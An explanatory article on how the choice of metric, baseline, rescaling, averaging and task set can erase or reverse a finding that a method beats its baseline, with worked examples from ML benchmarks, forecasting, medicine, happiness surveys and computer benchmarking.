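# How the choice of metric and baseline can reverse the conclusion that a method helps

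## Scores, baselines and the claim that a method helps

To show that a method helps, a researcher usually scores its outputs and those of an older or simpler baseline, then reports the gap. Changing the scoring rule, the scale of the scores or the baseline can shrink that gap, erase it or reverse it, even if the method stays the same.

*The Metric Picks the Winner* (Bisht and Agarwal, 2026) compares six models on a cell biology contest to predict how the activity of about 13,000 genes changes when a cell is exposed to an unfamiliar drug. The score is a weighted average of squared errors, one per gene. Bisht and Agarwal did not have the contest's official weights at first, so they used a stand-in that gives less weight to genes whose readings vary a lot. A simple linear model came first under the stand-in but fifth under the official weights, which favour the genes that each drug actually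 moves. A model that copies the measured responses of similar drugs rose from sixth to third. Bisht and Agarwal describe the two rankings as almost the reverse of each other, which is too strong, since only six of the fifteen pairs of models change order. They also scored the two deep networks on five splits of the data under the stand-in but on only two under the official weights. Still, the changes in order include the ones that mattered most to them, since the linear model beats the deep networks under the stand-in and loses to them under the official weights.

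Researchers have long been concerned about metrics. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation methods published from 1981 to 2024. Of the 192 papers they took from the main archive of language processing research, 90 dealt with metrics, more than dealt with data, hypotheses or reporting.

### What the claim contains

A metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a score. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, describe it as a mathematically defined function that quantifies one criterion, such as correctness. In practice the rule covers every step between the raw output and the number, including steps that look minor. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, kept a language model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems fixed and changed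 only the filter that picks the final answer out of the text. Accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566, though this was one model on one task.

A baseline is the system, procedure or trivial rule that a method is compared with, such as last year's model, a competitor's product, or "always predict the average". The effect is the difference or ratio between the method's score and the baseline's. If the method scores 0.60 and the baseline 0.50, the difference is 0.10 and the ratio is 1.2.

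"The method helps" is therefore short for a claim with four parts. Write A for the method's outputs, B for the baseline's outputs, m for the metric and T for the set of tasks. The method helps if

m(A, T) > m(B, T),

or the other way round for a metric that counts errors, where lower is better. Two people who fill in m, B or T differently can reach opposite verdicts about the same method without either of them making a mistake.

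In a claim that a method helps, the set of tasks is the easiest part to leave out. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested forecasting methods at Field Nation, a company that runs a marketplace for technical repair work. Their baseline was the formula the company already used, which took last year's figure for the same month and adjusted it for recent momentum. On forecasts of the total value of work across the market, the formula ranked second of 19 methods, and none beat it by a statistically distinguishable margin. On forecasts for 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25.

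The two comparisons differed in lesser ways, such as the number of methods and the error measure. When Islam and Mohammed reran both with the same 19 methods and forecast dates, the formula placed second on the total and 17th on the customers. Changing the error measure on the total moved the formula up to first. That leaves the unit of analysis as the cause, and the claim that the formula is hard to beat holds for the market total but not for the customers. Individual swings cancel out in the total, and almost any method can fit a series that smooth. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, against 32% for the median customer. Splitting the market into only five groups of customers dropped the formula from second to 14th of 19 on median percentage error.

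### Scores for yes-or-no predictions

Many disputes about metrics concern classifiers, which sort cases into positive and negative. The share of cases that are truly positive is called the prevalence. If 100 of 1,000 cases are truly positive, the prevalence is 10%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates medical metrics with data on 894 women with an ovarian tumour, of whom 434 had a malignant one, a prevalence of 49%. The prevalence of fraud and rare diseases is often far below 1%.

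Most classifiers first give each case a score, and a user then picks a threshold, the score above which a case gets the label "positive". Suppose that at the chosen threshold the classifier catches 60 of the 100 positives and raises 40 false alarms. A confusion table sets out the four possible outcomes:

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
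| Truly negative | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The common metrics are different ways of dividing up this table, and Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, give the standard formulas:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases with the right label: (60 + 860) / 1,000 = 0.92.
- Precision is the share of positive labels that are right: 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60.
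- Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true positives that the classifier catches: 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which also comes to 0.60.

Precision and recall are equal here only because there happen to be 40 false alarms and 40 missed positives. When they differ, F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

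Lowering the threshold lets the classifier catch 80 positives but produces 160 false alarms. Recall rises to 0.80, precision falls to 0.33 and F1 falls to 0.47. Accuracy is 0.82. A trivial baseline that labels every case negative is right about all 900 negatives, so its accuracy is 0.90. Its recall is zero, and its F1 is zero by convention. Scored on the same 1,000 labels, the classifier is therefore 0.08 worse than the baseline on accuracy but 0.47 better on F1.

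All of these scores need a threshold. A ranking metric doesn't, because it measures only how well the classifier orders the cases. The usual choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of negatives classified as positive as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. A classifier that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that orders the cases perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

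The confusion table only loosely constrains AUROC. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, AUROC depends on how the classifier orders 90,000 positive-negative pairs. The 60 true positives all score above the 860 true negatives, so 51,600 pairs are ordered correctly. The 40 false negatives all score below the 40 false positives, so 1,600 pairs are ordered incorrectly. The table doesn't determine the order of the other 36,800 pairs, so AUROC could lie anywhere between 0.57 and 0.98. Two classifiers with identical precision, recall and F1 may therefore order the cases very differently.

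A model's score can also stay the same while the decisions based on it get worse. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from their ovarian tumour model by 100 would not change its AUROC, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order. But a surgeon who kept to the usual threshold of 10% would advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

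### How a conclusion can change

A reversal is a change in the sign of an effect or in which of two effects is larger. People also use the word when an effect merely appears or disappears. These outcomes need different evidence, and calling them all reversals makes some findings sound more dramatic than they are.

A change of sign means that the method helps under one metric and hurts under another, as with accuracy and F1 above. Standard metrics can produce one. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for predictions from biomedical tables, compares model rankings under AUROC with those under AUPRC, a ranking metric built from precision and recall. The two rankings mostly agree, with a median correlation of 0.93 across 48 datasets, but the top model differs on 19 of them. On each of those 19, at least one pair of models swaps places, so a paper that treated one of the pair as the method and the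 other as the baseline could report a gain or a loss depending on the metric. Some of the swaps are probably between nearly tied models.

Simply restating two final scores on a new scale cannot change the sign, provided the new scale keeps their order. A score of 0.60 beats 0.50 whether the comparison is a difference, a ratio or a gap in log-odds. (The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 1; for p = 0.90 it is about 2.20.)

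The choice of scale can change which of two effects is larger. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The effects are equal as differences, at 5 each, but as ratios they are 2 and 1.33, so the first group seems to benefit more. If the last figure were 22 instead of 20, the second group would gain more as a difference (7 against 5) but less as a ratio (1.47 against 2). The treatment helps both groups on either scale, but the scale can change which group it appears to help more. The same problem arises in machine learning when asking whether a method helps weak models more than strong ones.

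Medical statisticians have long distinguished two kinds of interaction between treatment and subgroup. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* calls an interaction quantitative if a treatment benefits every subgroup but some more than others, and qualitative if it benefits one subgroup and is useless or harmful in another. The breast cancer drug tamoxifen shows a quantitative interaction, because it helps patients with early tumours whether or not the tumours carry oestrogen receptors, but helps more when they do. A claim that one subgroup benefits more than another can depend on the choice of scale, but a claim that the effects have opposite signs is more robust. In a simple case from *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another on every scale that preserves the order of the measurements.

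A gain on one metric with no detectable gain on a second is weaker evidence than a change of sign, because it does not show that the method does harm on the second. The second test may be so easy that every system scores near the top, which is a ceiling effect, or the question may have become broader. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of it. Some pairs of language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, differ significantly in the first kind of accuracy but not in the second, even though both analyses use the same answers.

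### Reversals and chance

Chance can also reverse a conclusion when the metric and baseline are fixed. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. The number correct has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so another hundred questions of the same kind could easily put A ahead. Wang calls this variation between sets of questions data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which arises because a language model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

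Better analysis can reduce the noise in a comparison between models. Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level if the analyst treats their results as independent samples. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

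Training adds further variation that an error bar based on the test questions doesn't include. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports repeat training runs with the same data and settings but a different random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Scores varied between runs about twice as much as the ±3.4 points that a test of 1,000 items implies. Singh found something similar with GPTQ and AWQ, two methods for compressing language models that use a small sample of text to decide how to round the model's numbers. Drawing a different sample was enough to reverse which method led in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. In the most extreme of the eight, GPTQ alone was right on 9.1% of the test items and AWQ alone on 8.5%, so these differences nearly cancelled out and left an average gap of 0.58 points.

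An evaluator can tell whether a reversal comes from noise or from the metric by collecting more data. A reversal caused by noise fades as the evaluator adds questions, attempts and training runs, while one caused by the metric persists because two scoring rules applied to the same outputs give the same two results every time. Both causes can be present, as when two metrics disagree about a pair of nearly tied models on one sample and agree on the next. The safest evidence of a reversal is a pair of opposite effects, each too large to be explained by its own noise.

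The forecasts at Field Nation pass that test. When Islam and Mohammed redrew their panel of customers 2,000 times, the company's formula ranked 23rd in 1,992 of the redraws. On the market total, ten of the 24 other methods did significantly worse than the formula. On individual customers, 19 of the 24 did significantly better. Since only five did not, at least five of the ten that were significantly worse on the total must have been significantly better on individual customers.

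## When rescaling or averaging scores can reverse a result

Most published scores are averages over tasks, questions or people. If a rescaling always keeps higher scores higher, applying it to two averages doesn't change which is higher, but applying it to the individual scores before averaging can.

Suppose a baseline scores 0.50 on one task and 0.98 on another, while a new method scores 0.60 and 0.90.

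| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Method, accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Baseline, log-odds | 0.00 | 3.89 | 1.95 |
| Method, log-odds | 0.41 | 2.20 | 1.30 |

The method has higher mean accuracy than the baseline but lower mean log-odds. Its accuracy is 0.10 higher on the first task and 0.08 lower on the second. Log-odds magnify differences near 100% accuracy, and on the second task the method's error rate is 10% while the baseline's is 2%. In log-odds, the method's deficit on that task is therefore about four times as large as its lead on the first.

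Both averages are correct. Mean accuracy suits a user who will ask equal numbers of questions from the two tasks and wants as many right answers as possible. A user who relies on the system for the second task and has to clean up after each failure has reason to prefer a scale that penalises the fivefold rise in errors.

### When the order of two averages is safe

Some pairs of averages keep their order under every increasing rescaling. We can check whether a pair does by sorting each system's scores from lowest to highest and comparing the two lists place by place. If one system's score is at least as high at every place and higher at one or more, that system has first-order stochastic dominance over the other. An increasing rescaling preserves each of these comparisons, so it also preserves the order of the averages.

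An equivalent definition of dominance uses pass marks. One system dominates another if, at every pass mark, at least as large a share of its scores pass, and at some pass mark a larger share do. This definition shows why rescaling can reverse the order of two systems when neither dominates. In the example, both of the method's scores pass at a mark of 0.55, but only one of the baseline's does. At a mark of 0.95, one of the baseline's scores passes and neither of the method's does. If each score is replaced with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average is the share that pass, so the method has the higher average at 0.55 and the baseline has the higher average at 0.95.

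A pass mark isn't a strictly increasing scale, because all the scores on each side of it count the same. Adding a tiny fraction of the original score fixes that without changing which system wins. The same construction works for any two systems if neither dominates the other. Each system has the higher pass rate at some pass mark, so each has the higher average on some strictly increasing scale.

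Rescaling can reverse a result when an evaluator averages scores that can take more than two values, such as accuracies on different tasks. This can't happen with accuracy on a single pool of right-or-wrong questions, because each answer scores either 0 or 1 and there are no intermediate scores for a new scale to shift.

A system that scores 0.50 and 0.90 on two tasks dominates one that scores 0.80 and 0.40, even though it loses the first task. But dominance guarantees that rescaling can't reverse the result only if the same rescaling applies to every task. If each task has its own scale, an evaluator could stretch the first task's scale until the second system had the higher average, and only a system that won every task would be safe from a reversal.

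Medians are less sensitive to rescaling than means. With an odd number of scores, the same score stays in the middle on any increasing scale, so rescaling cannot change the order of two medians. But a median doesn't reflect how good the best scores are or how bad the worst ones are.

### Comparing two gains

Suppose a method raises a weak model's score from 10 to 20 and a strong model's from 40 to 60. The strong model gains more points (20 against 10) but improves by a smaller ratio (1.5 against 2). Normalised gain, a third measure, divides each gain by the largest gain possible from the starting score.

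The two gains cover separate parts of the scale, so a rescaling can stretch either part and make either gain the larger one. Their order would be the same on every increasing scale only if one range contained the other. For example, a gain from 10 to 60 is always larger than a gain from 20 to 40 because it includes that whole range. If the ranges only partly overlap, the order can still reverse. Gains from 10 to 30 and from 20 to 60 share the range from 20 to 30, so their order depends on whether the scale makes the distance from 10 to 20 larger or smaller than the distance from 30 to 60.

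If a method improves both a weak model and a strong one, the claim that it helps the weak model more holds on every scale only if the weak model ends up scoring at least as high as the strong one. The claim that it helps the strong model more can never hold on every scale, because the strong model starts higher, so the range between its scores before and after the method cannot contain the weak model's range.

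A difference between two such gains is an interaction. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add up, so that the gain is the same in both groups. In the example, raising every score to the power of about 0.43 does this. They warn against removing an interaction by moving to a scale nobody can interpret. A cube root might remove it, but makes little sense unless the outcome is a volume.

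Whether two factors appear to interact can depend on the scale of the outcome. In *Linear Model and Extensions*, Ding (2024) simulated 1,000 outcomes by adding two factors and random noise, then exponentiating the sum. A regression on the outcome found a highly significant interaction between the factors. The same regression on the logarithm of the outcome, where the simulated effects were additive, found no significant interaction.

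Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised the problem for psychology experiments that measure the probability of a correct response. Researchers use this probability to study something they cannot observe directly, such as the strength of a memory. Loftus argued that their conclusions mean little unless they specify how the probability relates to the hidden quantity. If that relation is curved, two factors can have additive effects on the hidden quantity and still interact in their effects on the probability.

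*Buy three but get only two* extends this argument to experiments with two factors at two levels each. These have three effects, one for each factor and one for the interaction, and the smallest is always uninterpretable. In the example of the weak and strong models, the strong model leads by 35 points on average and the method adds 15 on average. The interaction is 5, by the usual convention of halving the difference between the gains, so it is the effect that can't be interpreted.

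Berrington de González and Cox discuss a lung cancer study with the same pattern. Compared with people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, the risk was 21.7 times as high for people who only smoked, 10.2 times as high for people exposed only to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high for people with both exposures. Smoking looks more harmful to people exposed to asbestos when its effect is measured as a difference, because it added 32.9 to their relative risk and 20.7 to that of other people. It looks less harmful to them when its effect is measured as a ratio, because it multiplied their risk by 4.2 and that of other people by 21.7.

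The purpose of a study may determine which scale is right, though biology seldom does. The investigators wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on how many cancers smoking adds, so differences are the natural scale. The extra harm on this scale was not statistically significant, and Berrington de González and Cox conclude that a special programme is unnecessary. The data are too limited to support that conclusion firmly. The 95% confidence interval for people with both exposures runs from 20.1 to 88.6, so smoking could still add far more cancers among people exposed to asbestos than among others.

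When a treatment raises an outcome in one group and lowers it in another, no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can remove this qualitative interaction, because each effect keeps its direction. Berrington de González and Cox give an example from a large British study of hormone-replacement therapy. Among women with a body mass index below 25, those who had used one type of the therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of those who had not. Among obese women, the ratio was 0.67. Both confidence intervals exclude 1, so chance is unlikely to explain either effect.

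This protection extends to averages only if the evaluator rescales after averaging. Rescaling the individual scores first can change the sign of the effect within a single group, as it did for the two tasks at the start. This cannot happen with disease risks, because each woman either develops the cancer or does not.

### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists who study happiness have examined this problem closely. Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, consider surveys that ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". The answers put people in order but don't show how far apart they are.

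Researchers often assume that happiness varies continuously, that each person picks an answer by comparing their happiness with two cut-offs, and that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. With the cut-offs set at 0 and 1, the shares of the three answers determine the mean and the standard deviation of each curve. One of Bond and Lang's examples has these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
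|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Estimated mean | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Estimated standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Group B has more people at the top and fewer at the bottom, so it looks happier. But its distribution is also wider, and the two cumulative distributions cross at the 13th percentile. Below that point, people in B are less happy than people at the same rank in A. Because neither group is happier at every rank, there must be a scale on which A has the higher average.

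Bond and Lang supply one. They replace each happiness level x with −e^(−cx), where c is a positive constant. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the bottom of the scale and squeezes the top. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2).

A larger spread lowers this average, and as c increases, this effect grows faster than the effect of a higher mean. With the figures in the table, A overtakes B once c exceeds about 1.75. At that value, the scale is so severely curved that moving up by the width of the "pretty happy" band adds only about a sixth as much happiness as the previous move of the same size.

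The problem is general because two bell curves with different standard deviations always cross, and in large samples the estimated standard deviations are almost never exactly equal. Bond and Lang conclude that surveys like these can almost never rank two groups by average happiness without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed. The findings they could overturn include the claim that having children reduces happiness and the Easterlin paradox, which holds that people do not become happier as their country grows richer. The journal version, *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), reverses standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research using transformations that Bond and Lang consider plausible.

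A crossing may be too far out in the tails to matter, though. Berrington de González and Cox point out that real data rarely follow a bell curve closely at the extremes. They suggest dividing the difference in means by the difference in standard deviations, and taking a crossing seriously only if the result is roughly between −2 and 2. In Bond and Lang's example the result is about 1.1, so the crossing is worth taking seriously. If the standard deviations were 0.59 and 0.60 instead, the result would be 10, and the crossing would be too far out to matter.

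Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) replied with data in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, asking how far a survey scale would have to depart from equal spacing before a published result changed sign. Their measure of distortion, C, is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole range.

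Suppose everyone in group A answers 2 on a three-point scale, while 40% of group B answer 1 and 60% answer 3. With equal spacing, B has the higher mean, 2.2 against 2. A's mean becomes higher once the gap between 1 and 2 is more than 60% of the scale's range. Gaps of 60% and 40% have a C of 0.2, so B stays ahead under any distortion with a smaller C.

To find out which distortions are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in the United States and Britain how far apart they had taken the answers on an 11-point life satisfaction scale to be. People showed the gaps by moving sliders. Among the 883 who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17, after correcting for people who left sliders near their random starting positions. Around 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their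 actual height, gave values of C between 0.12 and 0.24. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range.

They then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% could change sign on some increasing scale, so Bond and Lang's warning holds in principle. Within the plausible range, the share fell to 25%. Most of these estimates were for control variables that the papers had not printed. Among the estimates that the papers based their conclusions on, almost none that were significant at the 5% level could change sign within that range.

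Results with stronger original evidence were much more robust. About 85% of the main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose their significance within the plausible range, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant at the 5% level on every increasing scale. Wellbeing results were no less robust than those on other subjects. In the five leading economics journals, 41% of wellbeing estimates could change sign on some scale, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

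A C of 0.2 is a larger distortion than it may sound. On an 11-point scale, it means that the standard deviation of the gaps is 60% of the average gap, and sliders left in random positions have an average C of only about 0.3. But people's individual quirks partly cancel out when researchers average over a group, so the distortion shared by a whole population is probably smaller than a typical person's.

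The reply also tests a narrower problem than the one Bond and Lang raised. Kaiser and Lepinteur change the distances between answers but treat everyone who gives the same answer as equally happy. Under that assumption, group B in Bond and Lang's table stays ahead whatever those distances are, because it has more people in the top category and fewer in the bottom one. But Bond and Lang's reversal depends on how happiness varies within the categories, which Kaiser and Lepinteur checked separately. They measured life satisfaction both in categories and on a continuous scale, and found nearly identical regression coefficients. This is reassuring for the 10- and 11-point scales that supply 58% of their estimates, but less so for three-point scales like Bond and Lang's, which supply almost none.

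Comparisons between effects were much less robust than the effects' signs. Unemployment lowered wellbeing on every increasing scale, but the ratio of its effect to that of income, which economists use to put a price on losing a job, depended heavily on the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that this ratio, averaged across papers, ranged from −2 to −5 within the plausible range of distortion. The ratio was steadier in a survey of 1.2 million Americans, but the implied compensation still varied widely. With equal spacing, someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to compensate for being unemployed. With a C of up to 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

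### Ratios to a reference system

Dividing scores by those of a reference system also rescales them, giving each task its own scale. Computer engineers ran into the consequences of this in the 1980s, when they tried to summarize a machine's speed on several programs in a single number. Suppose machine A takes 1 second on one program and 1,000 seconds on another, while machine B takes 10 and 100 seconds.

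| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average time relative to A | 1 | 5.05 |
| Average time relative to B | 5.05 | 1 |
| Geometric mean (seconds) | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 |

Lower is better in every row. With A as the reference, B takes 10 times as long on the first program and 0.1 times as long on the second, an average of 5.05, so A seems about five times as fast. With B as the reference, the same calculation makes B seem about five times as fast. The reference machine wins either way because a tenfold slowdown raises a ratio of 1 by 9, while a tenfold speedup lowers it by only 0.9.

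Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for such normalised results. For two numbers, it is the square root of their product, so a tenfold slowdown and a tenfold speed-up cancel out. Changing the reference divides every machine's geometric mean by the same number, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Here A and B tie whichever one is the reference.

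Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". He held that the true measure of a computer is the time it needs to finish a given amount of work. Running both programs once takes A 1,001 seconds and B 110, so B is about nine times as fast, but the geometric mean does not show this difference. Smith's remedy was to add up the times before dividing by a reference machine's total, so that the choice of reference changes the units but not the ranking.

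Smith used one of Fleming and Wallace's own examples to argue against them. Three processors run two programs, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. Y is the slowest by weighted average time, at 38 compared with 28 for X and 32 for Z, but the fastest by weighted geometric mean, at 23.0 compared with 26.4 for X and 30.3 for Z.

Smith's case is strong when the evaluator knows how often people will run each program. The total times in the first example assume one run of each. If people ran the first program 100 times for every run of the second, both machines would need 1,100 seconds, and at any higher ratio A would be faster. The geometric mean does not require choosing a workload, but it cannot predict how long any particular workload will take. Halving a program's time lowers the mean by the same factor whether the program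 takes one second or a thousand, which is reasonable for a general index of engineering progress but unhelpful to a buyer with a known job to run.

Ranking machines by average speed instead of total time can completely reverse their order. Smith adds a third machine that takes 20 seconds on each program, 40 in total, and assumes each program performs 100 million operations. The average speeds of the three machines are then 50.1, 5.5 and 5.0 million operations per second, so the machine with the longest total time ranks first and the one with the shortest ranks last. The first machine runs one program very fast, which keeps its average high however long the other program takes. The harmonic mean, which here equals total operations divided by total time, gives 0.2, 1.8 and 5.0, matching the ranking by total time.

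Researchers who train programs to play video games have the same difficulty, since they often express scores relative to human players' scores. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked seven learning methods on 46 Atari games and found that the order differed depending on whether it used the mean or the median of these scores. A few games dominate the mean, such as Atlantis, where programs score orders of magnitude higher than people.

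### The choice of tasks

Leaving a task out of an average gives it a weight of zero, so the choice of tasks can reverse a result much as the choice of scale can. If a method beats its baseline on every task, no selection of tasks can reverse the result, but otherwise there is some selection on which the method does no better than the baseline.

Dehghani and colleagues measured how often this happened on the benchmarks of the time. They ranked 55 language models by their scores on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE, an eight-task test of language understanding. Six models came first on at least one set. Almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the order of the top three. Many of the models were variants of the same design, so some of these changes were probably swaps between models with nearly equal scores.

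The pattern was similar in other fields. On a benchmark of 19 image tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with their ranking on the whole benchmark, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, leaving out one task could change the winner. One model led on the full benchmark, a second led without the path-finding task, and a third led without a task on nested lists.

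A benchmark that isn't designed for a particular use can also favour one kind of model because of what its tasks have in common. Dehghani and colleagues note that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, ask a model to relate two or more pieces of text. This suits transformers, the design behind most current language models, because they can compare every word of one text with every word of the other. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that a different but equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop other designs.

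## Ceiling and floor effects

If every system gets nearly every question on a task right, or nearly every question wrong, the scores hardly differ, and the task adds almost nothing to the gap between the systems' averages across tasks. These ceiling and floor effects can make a useful method look useless, or make it seem to help one kind of model more than another.

### How a ceiling hides a gain

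Suppose a method adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. A weak model and a strong model each take a 200-question test with and without the method.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the method | 50.0% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy with the method | 62.2% | 98.2% |
| Gain in percentage points | 12.2 | 1.2 |
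| Extra correct answers out of 200 | 24.5 | 2.3 |
| Standard error of the score without the method | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |

The weak model's gain is about 3.5 times the standard error of a single score, while the strong model's gain is about equal to that standard error. If an evaluator treats the scores with and without the method as independent samples, the weak model's gain is significant at the 5% level, but the strong model's is far from significant. The strong model would need a test of about 2,200 questions to provide equally good evidence.

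Comparing the two sets of answers question by question doesn't solve the problem. Without the method, the strong model gets only six questions wrong. A sign test, which counts only the questions where one set of answers is right and the other is wrong, needs at least six such questions, all favouring the same side, to reach the 5% level. The method would therefore have to fix all six errors and cause no new ones. With anything short of a perfect score, the test can't detect an improvement, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the method has no effect.

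The same numbers can support a false claim that the method helps weak models more. The method adds ten times as many points to the weak model's accuracy as to the strong model's, but the two gains are equal in log-odds. The strong model has the higher normalised gain, since the method removes 39% of its errors and 24% of the weak model's. A model at 97% can gain at most 3 points, so any method that adds more than that to the weak model will seem to help the weak model more, even if it removes all of the strong model's errors.

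Converting the scores to log-odds makes the gains comparable but doesn't supply the missing evidence. If the strong model's correct answers rise from 194 to 196, the estimated gain is 0.42 in log-odds, and if they rise to 197, it is 0.71. Near the ceiling, a single question can therefore change whether the method appears to help strong models more or less than weak ones.

### Where the real ceiling lies

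The highest score a system can reach may be well below 100%. *Ceiling Effects*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, compares C4, a program that learns a decision tree to classify cases, with 1R*, which learns a single rule. Over 14 datasets, C4 has an average accuracy of 85.9% and 1R* has 83.8%. Taking the better of the two on each dataset raises the average only to 87.4%. The notes conclude that both programs are close to the best score achievable in practice, and that there is only weak evidence that C4 is better.

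The 87.4% is only the best that these two programs achieve between them, and a third might do much better, so it doesn't establish a ceiling. To show that the data sets the limit, a researcher would need other evidence, such as pairs of cases with identical records but different correct labels, since no program can label both correctly.

C4's average lead also comes entirely from one dataset, labelled CH, where C4 scores 99.2% and 1R* scores 69.2%. A lead of 2.1 points averaged over 14 datasets amounts to about 29 points in total, and the gap on CH alone is 30 points. 1R* wins on four of the six datasets for which the notes give separate scores. On the 13 datasets other than CH, the programs are practically tied, averaging about 85% each. A ceiling might explain this tie, but the programs might also be equally good on those datasets.

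Mistakes in an answer key lower the ceiling too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions, which were later discovered. With 50 problems, each uncorrected mistake takes 2 percentage points from a system that solved the problem correctly, so three would have lowered the score from 98% to 92%.

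Errors in the answer key can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the key is wrong for 6 of 200 questions. System A answers 198 questions correctly, including those six, and system B answers 194 correctly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 198 | 194 |
| Correct answers that the key marks wrong | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong answers that the key marks right | 0 | 5 |
| Score according to the key | 192 | 198 |

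B scores higher because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key. That might happen if the mistakes are easy to make, or if B's training data included the key. Errors in the key matter little when systems score 40% and 60%, but near the ceiling they can outnumber the systems' real errors. Before interpreting a small difference there, an evaluator should have experts recheck the questions that the best systems are marked as failing.

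Models can reach a benchmark's ceiling quickly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) recalls predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. At 32%, a gain of 0.5 in log-odds would add 11.7 percentage points, but at 94% it adds only 2.3. A benchmark chosen for its sensitivity could therefore stop separating good methods from useless ones by the end of a project. Replacing it, or dropping saturated datasets from an average, restores some sensitivity but changes which tasks the claim covers.

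### Floors and all-or-nothing scores

Floors are common with metrics that give no partial credit, such as exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if all of it is right. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token in a 20-token answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^20.

| Per-token accuracy | Exact match on 20 tokens |
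|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

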